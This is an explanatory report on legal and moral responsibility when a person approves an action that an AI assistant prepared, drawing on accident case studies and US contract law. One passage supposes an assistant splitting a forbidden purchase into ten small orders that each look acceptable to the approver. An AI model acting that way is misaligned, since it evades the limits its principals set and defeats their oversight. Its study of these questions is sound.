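# Responsibility and liability when a person approves an action prepared by AI

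## What approving an AI-prepared action means

Many AI assistants now do most of the work on a task and leave the last step to a person. The assistant writes the email, fills in the order form, sets up the payment or edits the code. A person looks at the result, or at a short summary of it, and clicks send, pay, sign or approve. That click can turn a draft into an order that somebody has to pay for. An AI-prepared action is an act that an AI system has made ready but that takes effect only when a person approves it. The approver is the person who approves it, and to commit the action is to take the step that makes it effective. Two organisations are usually involved as well. The provider makes or supplies the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use and is often the approver's employer.

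People approved work they had not done long before AI. Executives sign letters that their assistants drafted, and engineers seal drawings that junior staff produced. Much of the law that applies to approving AI-prepared actions developed around arrangements like these. With an AI assistant, though, one person can be asked to approve far more actions in a day, often knowing less about how each was prepared.

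### From draft to act

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes a typical case. A "dot" is OpenAI's personal assistant, which looks for useful things to do before its user asks. In the example, the dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature also completes purchases with the user's approval.

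Meta's rival assistant, Muse, works in a similar way, but accounts of its launch differ on when it needs a person's approval. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Muse needs approval before it sends mail or completes a purchase. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says that such actions "can require" approval. If the second wording is accurate, Muse may complete some purchases that no one has clicked to approve.

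Designers choose where to put the click. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a scheme with three tiers (an "agent" here is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps):

- For routine, reversible actions, the agent goes ahead and keeps a log.
- For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel.
- For risky, costly or irreversible actions, it stops until the user approves, rejects or changes what it has prepared.

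Only the last tier involves approval in the full sense. In the middle tier, the action goes ahead because nobody objected, and the user may have been away from the screen. The scheme also lets the agent learn from habit, so if a user always approves web searches, the agent stops asking about them. This is convenient, but a user who approves requests carelessly can lose the chance to check similar actions later.

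Some assistants don't require a click for each action. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* (August 2026) covered a change that lets Anthropic's Claude write and send Gmail messages without asking for permission. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a mix of the two approaches, in which users define in advance what a dot may do on its own and a separate check runs before it acts. A user who gives standing permission agrees to a kind of act, while an approver agrees to one particular act with at least some description of it on the screen, which is why the click seems to matter so much.

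Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 2026, though some may not use them. Rijo (2026) reported in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* that 8% of US adults used "agentic AI", based on a survey of 7,675 people. A few weeks later, Bacudo (2026) reported in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. It found that 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. The two groups of respondents probably understood the terms differently, with some of SEON's counting any chatbot as an agent, because adoption can't have grown that fast in a few weeks.

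In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. These surveys did not count approvals, so they don't show how many AI-prepared actions people approve in a day.

### Four questions about one click

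Suppose an office manager needs 100 toner cartridges. She asks her firm's AI assistant to prepare the order, a summary comes up, and she clicks approve. A week later 1,000 cartridges arrive. At $50 each, the invoice is for $50,000 instead of $5,000.

It is tempting to ask simply who is responsible. But that runs together four questions, which can have different answers.

Attribution is the question of whether the law treats an act or a record as a given person's own. The supplier received an order from the firm's account, approved by an employee whose job includes ordering supplies. The order may well bind the firm just as if she had typed it herself, though contract law has its own rules about clicks and mistakes. Attribution doesn't depend on anyone having been careless, so even a careful person can make a binding order for the wrong thing.

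**Loss allocation** determines who bears the financial loss, regardless of who was at fault. If the order binds the firm, the firm owes the $50,000, but it may not bear the full loss. The supplier might take back 900 cartridges for a fee. The firm might have insurance. Its contract with the AI provider might promise compensation for errors, or it might cap what the provider owes, as software contracts commonly do.

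The provider may also have sold a faulty product. If a bug turned 100 into 1,000, the firm could try to recover its loss on that ground. Depending on the law, it may have to prove that the provider was at fault. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. The standard example is a manufacturer whose product leaves the factory with a defect and injures someone. In much of the United States, the injured person needs to show the defect and the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Legal systems differ on whether the same rule covers software or purely financial losses.

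For most approvers, being at fault means being negligent. Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts* defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care that results in injury to persons or damage to property. Reasonable care is the care an ordinary, prudent person would use in similar circumstances. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Negligence (of all persons); definition*, an act is negligent if a reasonably prudent person would foresee that it involved an unreasonable risk of injury and, using ordinary care, would not do it. A failure to act can also be negligent, but only if the person had a duty to act.

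To win a negligence lawsuit, the person suing has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Each of these has to be shown to be more likely than not. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages in these cases for purely financial losses, such as the cost of 900 unwanted cartridges. In practice, a firm is more likely to discipline its office manager than to sue her.

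Whether someone was careless in approving an AI-prepared order depends on what she saw. Suppose she wanted 100 units of toner and the assistant prepared an order for 1,000. If the summary read "1,000 units, $50,000" in large type, she will struggle to explain why she approved it. If it read "Toner reorder, usual supplier", with the quantity two screens away, the answer depends on whether a reasonable person in her job would have looked for the quantity. The supplier's form might instead count boxes of ten, so that the assistant's entry of 100 orders 1,000 units. The summary would then show the number she had in mind, and a reasonable person might well have approved it too, unless the total price was also on the screen.

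Doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals must meet a stricter standard, that of a competent member of their profession rather than an ordinary prudent person. They also owe duties to courts and licensing bodies, which can discipline them even when nobody lost money.

The approver's employer may also be liable for her fault. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose the office manager had approved an order on a client's account, and the client sued for the loss. If her carelessness was a legal wrong against the client, the firm would usually have to pay for it. She would, in principle, also be liable, but claimants tend to pursue the employer, which has the money or the insurance. The firm might separately be at fault itself, for instance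 because it gave her a tool it knew to be unreliable, or more orders to approve than anyone could have read.

**Does the approver deserve blame?** This is a moral question that a court ruling doesn't settle. The answer depends on what she knew, what she could have done and how she came to be the one clicking. Legal liability and blame don't always coincide. The firm may owe the full $50,000 although nobody behaved badly. If she had clicked without looking and the order happened to be right, there would be no loss and no claim, but many people would still think she had done her job badly. Another worry is that blame falls on whoever is nearest. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

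### When the approver could not check

All four questions are harder to answer when the approver could not realistically have caught the mistake. The record of a click doesn't show whether the person spent ten minutes on the order or half a second, or whether ten minutes would have revealed the mistake.

Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may follow a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Repetition probably makes this worse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many prompts click approve by reflex, and notes that too few prompts let irreversible damage through. Techlicious reported a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approved 93% of permission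 prompts. This figure does not show whether users approved by reflex, because someone who studied every prompt with care and found 93% of them harmless would produce the same rate. Determining that would require knowing how many of the bad requests were approved.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents that work on people's files, provides more direct evidence. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 cases, the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave the user too little information. It might show the agent's command but not what the command would do to the files, so even an attentive approver might learn nothing useful from it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits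 whatever code the script contains.

The prompt may also describe a step accurately but leave out what it leads to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) focuses on actions that are acceptable in isolation but complete something the user had ruled out. For example, the office manager's firm might forbid toner purchases above $10,000 a month. If the assistant split the purchase into ten orders of $5,000, each one would look fine to her, and she would need to have kept a running total to see that the third broke the limit.

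To check an action properly, an approver must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, according to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The approver also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable way to intervene that doesn't take too much time or effort. If any of these is missing, the check fails. The office manager with the boxes of ten lacked information. A new employee might see the total of $50,000 and not know that it was unusual. Someone else might know this but have no power to stop the order, or have a manager who counts approvals per hour. Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance undermine oversight, and they warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

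Time is the easiest of these gaps to measure. If a proper check takes three minutes and 200 requests arrive in a day, checking them all takes ten hours. Most people in that position will ration their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people supervised their AI assistants varied with the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time pressure they were under. This is sensible when attention is limited, but it also means that some approvals will be rubber-stamping, given without a review that could have changed the outcome. Some approvers rubber-stamp because they can't be bothered to open the order, while others open it and find nothing that would have revealed the error, or have 199 more waiting.

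## Accidents in which the nearest operator took the blame

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents at a nuclear plant, on an airliner and in a self-driving test car. Each involved an automated system that did most of the work and a person who was supposed to step in when it failed, though nobody was approving an action the system had prepared.

### Elish's argument

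The crumple zone at the front of a car protects the driver by absorbing much of the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the machine in a similar way. When the system fails, people hold the nearest operator responsible, even though that person had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. A company may arrange this deliberately, but Elish thinks it can also happen unintentionally.

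She thinks this happens because automation spreads control among many people but leaves responsibility with the operator. A modern airliner's behavior depends on its pilots, but also on the engineers who wrote the flight software, the managers who chose the training and the regulators who certified the autopilot. US federal rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. That wording has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying. Certification adds to the problem because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

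Elish notes that automation has made air travel much safer, and she does not object to it as such. She writes about public perception of fault, mainly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. But she expects perceptions to influence legal outcomes, partly because people who believe an accident was their fault may not use their rights.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had automatic systems for cooling its reactor in an emergency. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, two workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup water couldn't get through. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed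 open, and the water that should have cooled the core drained out through it.

The operators could see that something was wrong, but according to Elish, nothing in the control room showed them that a valve was in the wrong position. They also had to infer the amount of cooling water from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. With many alarms going off at once, they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

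Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident "primarily" to human error. An Associated Press story the next month began by blaming operators for turning a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems and recommended better control room design. But it also stated near the beginning of its report that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

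That statement is probably true, but it leaves out that the operators turned off the pumps because they were acting sensibly on wrong readings. It also leaves out that the plant's managers knew the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and chose to keep the reactor running. The workers who left the valves closed had instructions to test them in a way that saved time and money.

### Air France 447

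Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to signals from the pilots' controls. Normally, the computers override any input that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

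During the flight, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented stalls. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded, which called for pushing the nose down, but he kept pulling. When the other pilot tried to push it down, neither knew what the other was doing, because the design did not let a pilot feel how his colleague was moving the other control stick.

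The warning then became misleading. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

These pilots are harder to excuse than the operators at Three Mile Island. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never referred to it, though it adds that the A330 did not directly display the angle of its wings to the air. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, but argues that the airline industry had left them badly prepared to use it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring computers that did the flying, and research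 on automation has found that skills fade without practice.

France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the BEA faulted the aircraft's ergonomics as well as the pilots. According to Elish, American news outlets focused their headlines on the pilots. A CNN story said the pilots "did not know how to react", and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors, which had not yet been replaced on this aircraft.

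In May 2026, seventeen years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal took a different view and convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, fining each of them the maximum of €225,000. The court's summary of the ruling, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), sets out the companies' faults. Airbus had underrated the danger of the sensor failures and been slow to warn airlines about them. It had also not programmed the cockpit display to explain the failure in its first seconds, and the court thought such an explanation would have allowed the crew to react correctly. Air France had not trained its pilots for the situation, even though other crews had reported similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

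AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". The ruling goes further than Elish, who never claims that the operators' actions made no difference. It may not stand, because both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

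A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. It agreed that they had made mistakes but found no proof that these had caused the crash. Causation is often hard to prove when the fault lies far from the accident. A stall is easy to trace to how the pilot moved the stick, but tracing it to a training decision made in an office a year earlier requires an argument about what the pilot would have done differently. An approver's click is also easy to connect to the result, because it is the last step before the order goes out and a computer has usually logged it.

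### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automated system, and to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never identified that she was crossing the car's path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed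 the software to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, in case the alarm was false or to let the driver take control. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision altogether.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

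The investigators also found that Vasquez had often looked away from the road, which makes her a less clear example of a moral crumple zone. A television show was streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

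The NTSB also criticised Uber at length. The company had recently gone from two people in each car to one, which gave the remaining driver more to do and left nobody to notice if they stopped paying attention. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. When it did, it caught 18 drivers in less than a year breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB pointed out that people are consistently poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber could have predicted that some of its drivers would stop watching.

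In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, Arizona prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But in 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

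Elish wrote about the case before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and the agency's findings make her account look incomplete. Vasquez had a real opportunity to prevent the death. But her employer's decisions also contributed to the crash, and prosecutors charged only her, so she could be at fault and still carry more than her share of the blame.

Elish's paper also includes an early example of a person approving an action prepared by a machine. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers use the turn signal to approve each lane change their car was about to make by itself. The car would choose the moment and carry out the manoeuvre, but the driver would have authorised it. The approval would add safety only if the driver looked at the next lane first.

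### A list of books that did not exist

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a list of 15 recommended books in a summer supplement. Ten of the books did not exist, though the list credited them to well-known authors. Isabel Allende, for example, had never written a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also published the list.

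Buscaglia told 404 Media, a technology news site, that he normally checked material he got from AI but had not done so this time, and that the fault was entirely his. It is hard to dispute that he was at fault. He knew that AI tools make things up, and he had time to check. Searching for each title would have taken a minute or two, or about half an hour for the whole list, and required no special training or access to source code.

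An editor at King Features or someone at either newspaper could also have caught the errors by running the same searches. The *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement, although the paper had delivered it to subscribers under its own name. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, while the newspapers suffered only some embarrassment.

### Who could have caught the error

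Elish's term is useful for describing people who had little control over a failure. It is much less useful for someone like Buscaglia, and applying it to every approver would excuse people who didn't bother to look. Blame should depend on whether the approver had the means and time to make a check that would have revealed the error.

The clearest case of someone who could not have known is Elish's own counterexample, the technician operating a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. A software error made it show that no dose had been delivered when one had, so the technician would deliver another. The office manager whose supplier counts in boxes of ten is in a similar position, unless something else on her screen reveals the problem. The operators at Three Mile Island had more information, but their readings were misleading.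 The Air France pilots had a correct warning that they weren't prepared to interpret. Vasquez needed only to look at the road, though the job makes it hard to keep looking. Buscaglia could have found the problem just by using a search engine.

The technicians who had the least chance of noticing the problem largely escaped blame. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish thinks the technicians were spared partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. It probably also helped that nobody could point to something the technicians should have seen. This suggests that the people most at risk of unfair blame are those who appear to have had a chance to prevent the failure. An approval button makes a person appear to have had that chance,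 even when the screen shows them nothing useful.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and quoted a handful of headlines about them, which can show that this kind of blame occurs but not how often. Researchers have since run experiments on whom people blame when humans and machines make decisions together.

### A draft can wait

Someone might object that we can learn little from accidents like these about approving emails and orders. The Air France pilots had about four minutes, in the dark, with alarms sounding. An approver has time to read a draft twice, ask a colleague or come back to it after lunch, and if she sends it without doing any of these things, she chose to skip them.

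This is a good objection when there are only a few drafts, and it explains why Buscaglia's case looks so different from the pilots'. But many approvers have a queue, and they usually can't put off all of it even if any one draft can wait. Suppose an editor reviews 40 AI-written articles a day, and one in 200 contains a serious error. She will come across about one a week. If the AI improves and the rate falls to one in 2,000, she will see one every ten weeks. Her employer will be tempted to give her more articles to review, and she will find it harder to believe that the next one needs careful reading. The research on rare failures that the NTSB cited applies to her about as well as it does to a safety driver.

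Nobody could have given the Air France pilots more time once the aircraft was falling, but an editor's employer can give her more time for each article by assigning fewer or by accepting that some will come out a day late. If she misses an error because she had two minutes for each article, whoever set that limit shares the responsibility. She may still be at fault if she never said two minutes was too little, or if she would not have read more carefully with ten.

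### Responsibility pushed down to users

Researchers in other fields have adopted Elish's term, including in medicine, where some worry that clinicians will bear the liability for AI's mistakes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make a related criticism of AI safety work in general. They draw on research into industrial disasters showing that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In their view, much AI safety work concentrates on improving the model or leaves operators and users to notice risks for themselves, and ends up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers and consumers.

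Approval prompts can easily shift blame to the user in the same way. A provider that knows its assistant sometimes invents facts can, with little effort, add a notice asking users to check everything, which makes any error that gets through look like the user's. This is sometimes reasonable, since users often know things the provider can't, such as how much toner their office needs. It is harder to defend when software could have caught the error.

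Kroll and colleagues also suggest starting from the assumption that operators act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with what they know. This is a sensible way to begin an investigation because it directs attention to screens, training and workloads before investigators blame anyone. They should still test the assumption, as Vasquez's use of her phone shows. Kroll and colleagues would also rather remove a hazard than rely on someone to catch it. King Features, for example, could have used a program to check every title on the summer reading list against a library catalogue before the page went to print. This would have caught the ten invented books even if Buscaglia had never looked, though not a made-up plot for a real book.

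## Contracts: clicking accept on an order prepared by software

To collect its $50,000, the supplier that shipped 1,000 toner cartridges has to show that the office manager's firm agreed to buy them, whether or not she deserves blame.

In most of the United States, the place to start is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers that drafts laws for states to adopt, published it in 1999. The law firm Proskauer notes that every state except New York has adopted UETA, with minor variations. The drafters' official comments aren't law, but they help judges interpret it. The drafters wanted to ensure that nobody could escape a contract merely because it was electronic. They left most other questions to ordinary contract law, and most payments to other statutes.

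### Whose order it is

Under UETA, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to or associates with a record, intending to sign it. In the drafters' view, the usual click on "I agree" at the end of an online purchase qualifies, because the customer clicks to get the goods and accepts that she will have to pay. The person must intend to do something with legal effect, so someone who uses a digital key only to log in has not signed anything, even if she could have used the same key to sign a contract.

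The office manager's click on "approve" would usually be a signature, since she knew she was placing an order. It doesn't matter at this stage that she thought the order was for 100 cartridges, because she still intended to sign the record. A vaguer button might lead to a different result. If the assistant asked "Shall I sort out the toner?" and she clicked "yes", she could argue that she was asking for a draft order.

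Under section 9 of UETA, a record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. "Act" has a broad meaning in the comments, which include three examples of a purchase order that is the buyer's own. In one, the buyer types their name on the order. In another, an employee types it with the buyer's permission. In the third, the buyer's computer sends the order automatically when stock runs low. According to the comments, the rule ensures that a record is attributed to the person operating or programming a machine, not to the machine. So the firm can't disown an order by telling the supplier that the AI placed it. And because a "person" can be a company, the order is the firm's and not the office manager's, as long as she had authority to buy supplies.

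The last example also shows that the firm could have owed the money even if nobody had clicked. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed its terms. States have enacted this rule more or less as the drafters wrote it, as in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

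An assistant that waits for approval may not be an electronic agent under UETA, which defines one as a program used independently to start an action or respond to records, "in whole or in part, without review or action by an individual". When the office manager approves an order, an individual has acted, even if she barely looked at it. On this reading, the assistant only prepared the order and she placed it. The words "in whole or in part" could support the opposite view, since the assistant might have chosen the supplier, the product and the quantity without her.

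The order is attributed to the firm under either reading. Her click mainly makes the order easier to prove. It can also make it harder for the firm to get out of the order, because she had a chance to stop it.

The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute, has a similar rule. Section 7001(h), in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2004), prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The section doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so courts have to look elsewhere. E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent refers to review or action by an individual "at the time of the action or response", which makes the definition even harder to apply to an assistant that waits for a person to click accept.

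Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, argued for borrowing from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, instead of treating software as an extension of its user. A human agent who exceeds her authority doesn't always bind her employer. If the same were true of software, a firm might not be bound by an order its software had no authority to place, unless the supplier reasonably believed the software had that authority. This would help people who let software place orders unsupervised more than people who approve orders, because approving an order normally supplies the authority for it.

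In agency law, approving an act after it has happened is called ratification, and it generally doesn't bind a person who didn't know the important facts. Someone who clicks accept before the order goes out can't rely on that rule, even if she knew just as little.

### Signing without reading

In contract law, a signature generally binds the signer whether or not she read the document. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although nobody can sue her for failing to do it. It means that not having read the document is no defence. The other party sees only the signature and cannot tell how carefully she read.

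UETA's drafters reason about clicks in much the same way. They describe a website visitor who clicks "I agree" to a condition on how she may use the site's information. They think the condition should bind her if she had to click after "having the ability to see" it, without asking whether she looked.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce online terms that a website hid behind an obscure link, because the user had no fair notice of them. A firm will have trouble using this argument against a supplier whose website clearly displayed the quantity and price to whoever was ordering, even if the firm's assistant showed the approver only "Toner reorder, usual supplier". The supplier didn't write that summary and probably never saw it. It received a complete order for 1,000 units. The firm chose to deal through software that left out the details, so its complaint is against the assistant's provider.

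### Taking back an order for 1,000 widgets

Sometimes a buyer can undo a mistake. The drafters' example is a buyer who wants 100 widgets, types 1,000 and sends the order before noticing. Section 10(2) of UETA may let her cancel, but only if she meets several conditions:

1. She is an individual dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as an online shop where no employee reads the orders.
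2. The error was her own.
3. The shop's software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
4. When she learns of the error, she promptly tells the seller about it and says she didn't intend to be bound.
5. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the seller asks her to.
6. She has not used the goods or received any benefit from them.

The drafters limited this right to dealings with machines because a machine may ship the goods before anyone can correct the order. Two people have a better chance of correcting a mistake in time. Sellers can't remove the right by contract, so an "all sales are final" term would not defeat it. But someone who bought information by mistake can't meet the last condition, because they have already benefited from seeing it and can't give that benefit back. The drafters also exclude purchases whose value changes before the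 buyer can return them, which would probably rule out most mistaken orders for shares.

In practice, many claims will fail on the third condition. According to Comment 5, a seller can program its software to show a "confirmation screen" with all the information the buyer initially approved, or to send back a confirmation that the buyer has to accept before the deal is complete. Both give the buyer an opportunity to correct the error, so section 10(2) does not apply and she has to rely on other law.

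The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add these screens, which are useful to a buyer who sees three a week. But the rule depends on whether the buyer had an opportunity to correct the error, with no exception for one who has seen 200 screens that day and stopped reading them. She loses her right to cancel even if the screen was never likely to make her notice the error. She may still have a case if the screen left out the quantity, because she then had no real opportunity to correct it.

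The office manager's other problem is that she was buying for her firm. Section 10(2) gives the right to "the individual" rather than to a "person", which UETA defines to include companies. Section 14 expressly mentions individuals acting "for another person", but section 10(2) does not. A court could read that omission as limiting section 10(2) to people who buy for themselves, or it could decide that an employee's slip deserves the same treatment.

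Buying through an AI assistant complicates this, because there may be two confirmation screens. The shop shows one to the assistant, which clicks through it, and the assistant shows its own summary to the buyer. Section 10(2) refers to the opportunity that the seller's software provided. A seller would say that anyone could read its page, including the assistant. If the seller instead takes orders through a direct software link with no confirmation step, it has provided no opportunity. A buyer who mistyped the quantity could then claim the right to cancel, even though she approved her assistant's summary. The seller would probably reply that she made the error while dealing with her own assistant.

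### When the buyer's own assistant makes the error

Now suppose the software makes the mistake instead of the buyer. The office manager asks for 100 cartridges, and her assistant writes 1,000. In a similar example from Proskauer, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the AI orders 101 two-packs.

Section 10(2) doesn't cover this, because it applies only to errors that an individual made. Comment 4 explicitly classifies an error by an electronic agent as a "system error". Unless the parties had agreed on a way of catching errors, the general law of mistake applies. If an assistant that waits for approval is not an electronic agent, the comment doesn't strictly apply to it, but the wording of section 10(2) still excludes its errors.

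The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the section more broadly, as allowing individuals to avoid transactions that an AI shopping agent entered into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error". The text of UETA is much narrower, because it requires that the user herself made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent.

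The Forum's reading does work when the assistant belongs to the retailer. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 into the retailer's chatbot, she is dealing with another person's electronic agent, and section 10(2) may help her. If she types 100 and the chatbot records 1,000, that is a system error again, but the retailer would find it awkward to insist on 1,000 when its own records show that she asked for 100. An assistant that she uses to shop elsewhere is different, because the drafters regard a program that a person employs as that person's tool.

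She could argue that her approval was itself an error by an individual, because she meant to approve 100 units and approved 1,000. But a judge would want to know what was on the screen when she clicked, and if it showed "1,000 units, $50,000", the argument is unlikely to persuade the judge.

Businesses can protect themselves better by agreeing on a procedure for catching errors. Under section 10(1), if one party follows the agreed procedure and the other doesn't, the party that followed it can avoid an erroneous order that the procedure would have caught. This covers both human and machine errors. The drafters have in mind cases where a person mistypes an order or a computer changes it from 100 to 1,000 on its way to the seller. Suppose the firm and its supplier had agreed that the supplier would phone about any order above 500 units. If the firm did its part but the supplier never phoned,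 the firm could avoid the order.

Proskauer suggests that a human who confirms an AI-completed transaction might be part of such a procedure. This could hurt a careless approver. If the firm had promised the supplier that someone would check every order, and the approver clicked accept without looking, the firm would be the party that hadn't done what it agreed.

### The law of mistake

If nothing in UETA helps, the firm has to rely on the law of mistake. The usual US reference is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that courts often follow. Under section 153, which covers a mistake by only one party, the firm can cancel if its mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract and made the deal materially worse for it. The firm must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake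 or caused it. Even then, the firm cannot cancel if it bore the risk of the mistake under section 154.

An order for ten times too many cartridges easily meets the first part of this test. It is usually harder to show that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake. If the firm had ordered 100 cartridges a month for three years, an order for 1,000 should have looked odd, but the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake if the firm was a new customer. It is difficult to show that enforcing the order would be unconscionable when the price is fair and the goods are usable, though the firm would have a better case if it called within an hour, before the supplier had shipped anything.

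Under section 154, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract assigns it to her, if a court finds it reasonable to do so, or if she knew when making the contract that she had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treated it as sufficient. An approver who knows she hasn't looked at the quantity and clicks anyway seems to fit the last description. The office manager whose screen showed 100, when quantities on the supplier's form were in boxes of ten, doesn't fit it, because she believed she knew how many she was buying.

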